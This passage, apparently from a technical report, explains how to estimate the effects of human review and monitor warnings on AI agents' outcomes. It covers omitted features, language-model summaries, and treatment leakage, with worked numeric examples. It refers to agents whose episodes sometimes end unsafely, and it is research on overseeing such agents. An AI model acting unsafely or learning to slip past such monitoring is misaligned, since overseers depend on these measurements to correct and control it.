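The coding experiment uses nine inputs: a constant, the share of tests passed, and seven yes-or-no features. Four of these features describe the test results: a visible contradiction, a visible contradiction when most tests pass, an error while running the code, and a repeat of the previous failure. The other three are a lack of progress, an earlier harmful note, and whether the agent's message contains a word such as "contradict" or "impossible". An agent that wrote "these two tests can't both be right" would not trigger this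 last feature.

The models that predict outcomes use many more inputs. For GPT-5 nano in the retail store, there are more than 1,100, including details of up to 28 earlier decisions. Sawarni and colleagues can use this many because errors in these predictions only make the estimates less precise.

### What happens when a feature is missing

If the propensities are known, leaving a feature out of the summary of the text history doesn't bias the augmented weighting estimate of the blip with randomised continuation. But the analyst may then miss that review helps in some situations and not others.

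The policy gain is more vulnerable. Suppose an agent makes two proposals, with invented numbers as follows. The second is ambiguous 90% of the time if nobody reviewed the first, and 10% of the time if somebody did. Clear second proposals succeed 80% of the time with or without review. Ambiguous ones succeed 60% of the time without review and 80% with it. Reviewing only the first proposal would therefore raise the success rate from 62% to 78%, a gain of 16 points.

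Now suppose that fair coin flips decide whether each review happens, and the analyst's features leave out ambiguity. Half of all second proposals are ambiguous, so the model assigns every second review the average effect, 10 points. The success rate is 79% with a first review and 71% without one. Half of the episodes in each group had a second review, so the analyst subtracts 5 points from both rates. The estimated gain is 74 − 66 = 8 points, half the true gain.

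More episodes wouldn't correct this error, and the usual check wouldn't reveal it. The true blip with randomised continuation is 8 points, and both the model and the augmented weighting score would estimate it correctly.

In this example, the analyst could fix the estimate by adding a variable for either ambiguity or whether the first proposal was reviewed. The effect model for the simulated phone includes whether an earlier proposal was reviewed, but the retail model includes only whether an earlier review changed a proposal. The researchers also ran nine policies directly, and the results suggest that this omission did not greatly distort the retail estimates.

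A misspecified effect model can be wrong even about the average blip if the probability of review varies. Suppose a program reviews half of ambiguous proposals and 90% of an equal number of clear ones, and review helps by 20 points on the ambiguous proposals and 0 points on the clear ones. The average blip is 10 points, but a model with a single effect would estimate 14.7. This is because the model weights each history by e(1 − e), where e is the probability of review, so proposals count for more when it is harder to predict whether the program will review them.

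If the propensities are unknown, the analyst has to estimate them from the features, and a missing feature can leave confounding, as leaving out the context did in the two-warning example. This can happen even if agent logs contain everything relevant, as He and colleagues argue, because the analyst's summary may discard some of it. Saving the propensity at each decision protects against this.

### Letting a model summarise the history

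A language model could convert the whole history into numbers, so nobody would have to choose features by hand. But a representation that keeps everything also keeps any information that perfectly predicts the intervention. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, studied this problem using questions such as whether a polite email gets a faster reply. An email's text determines whether it is polite, so a polite email can't be compared with a rude one that has the same text.

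Their method trains a language model to predict each text's outcome with and without the treatment. It then adjusts for only those two predictions, so it discards any wording that reveals the treatment but doesn't otherwise help predict the outcome. In their tests, confidence intervals from a simpler method that used only the outcome model almost never contained the true effect, and the new method did much better.

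For oversight, this method would work if a monitor reacted to something irrelevant, such as a harmless keyword, but not if the monitor always warned when the danger was high, because danger predicts the outcome and the method would have to keep it. Gui and Veitch's assumptions require overlap in the part of the text that matters, and no summary can create overlap that the data lack.

Sawarni and colleagues suggest that a language model could also propose features, which researchers would then test on held-out episodes. A model can easily recognise that "Sure, do it" is a confirmation. But if it reads the full transcript, its features may describe events after the intervention.

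*Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (2022) calls this problem *treatment leakage*, when the treatment has affected the text used for adjustment. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent gets a warning, and a language model labels each whole episode "cautious" or "careless". The label is "cautious" for 75% of warned episodes and 25% of unwarned ones. Cautious episodes end unsafely 10% of the time and careless ones 50%, with or without the warning. The warning therefore halves the unsafe rate, from 40% to 20%, but an analyst who compares episodes with the same label finds no effect.

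Knowing the propensities doesn't prevent this error. If the analyst uses the label to predict outcomes in the augmented weighting score, the estimate is also zero. That score remains valid with bad predictions only if they are based on information from before the coin toss.

Feng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation*, give an example of treatment leakage from a randomised pricing experiment, where someone might add "clearance" to a product's title after the decision to discount it. In a test with an artificial leaked feature, training the model with a penalty for encoding the treatment raised its score for ranking cases by treatment effect from −0.066 to 0.113, where random ranking scores about zero. They caution that the improved score isn't an unbiased measure of causal ranking, because the leaked feature was still present during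 evaluation. The penalty also doesn't make text written after the treatment valid as pre-treatment information.

A safer procedure is to cut the transcript at the frozen proposal and have the model write its summary before the coin toss. The analyst can then check for leakage by trying to predict the coin toss from the summary. If the coin is fair and the summary leaks nothing, no method should beat 50% on new episodes by more than chance. In the example above, guessing "warning" for every "cautious" episode and "no warning" for every "careless" one would be right 75% of the time.
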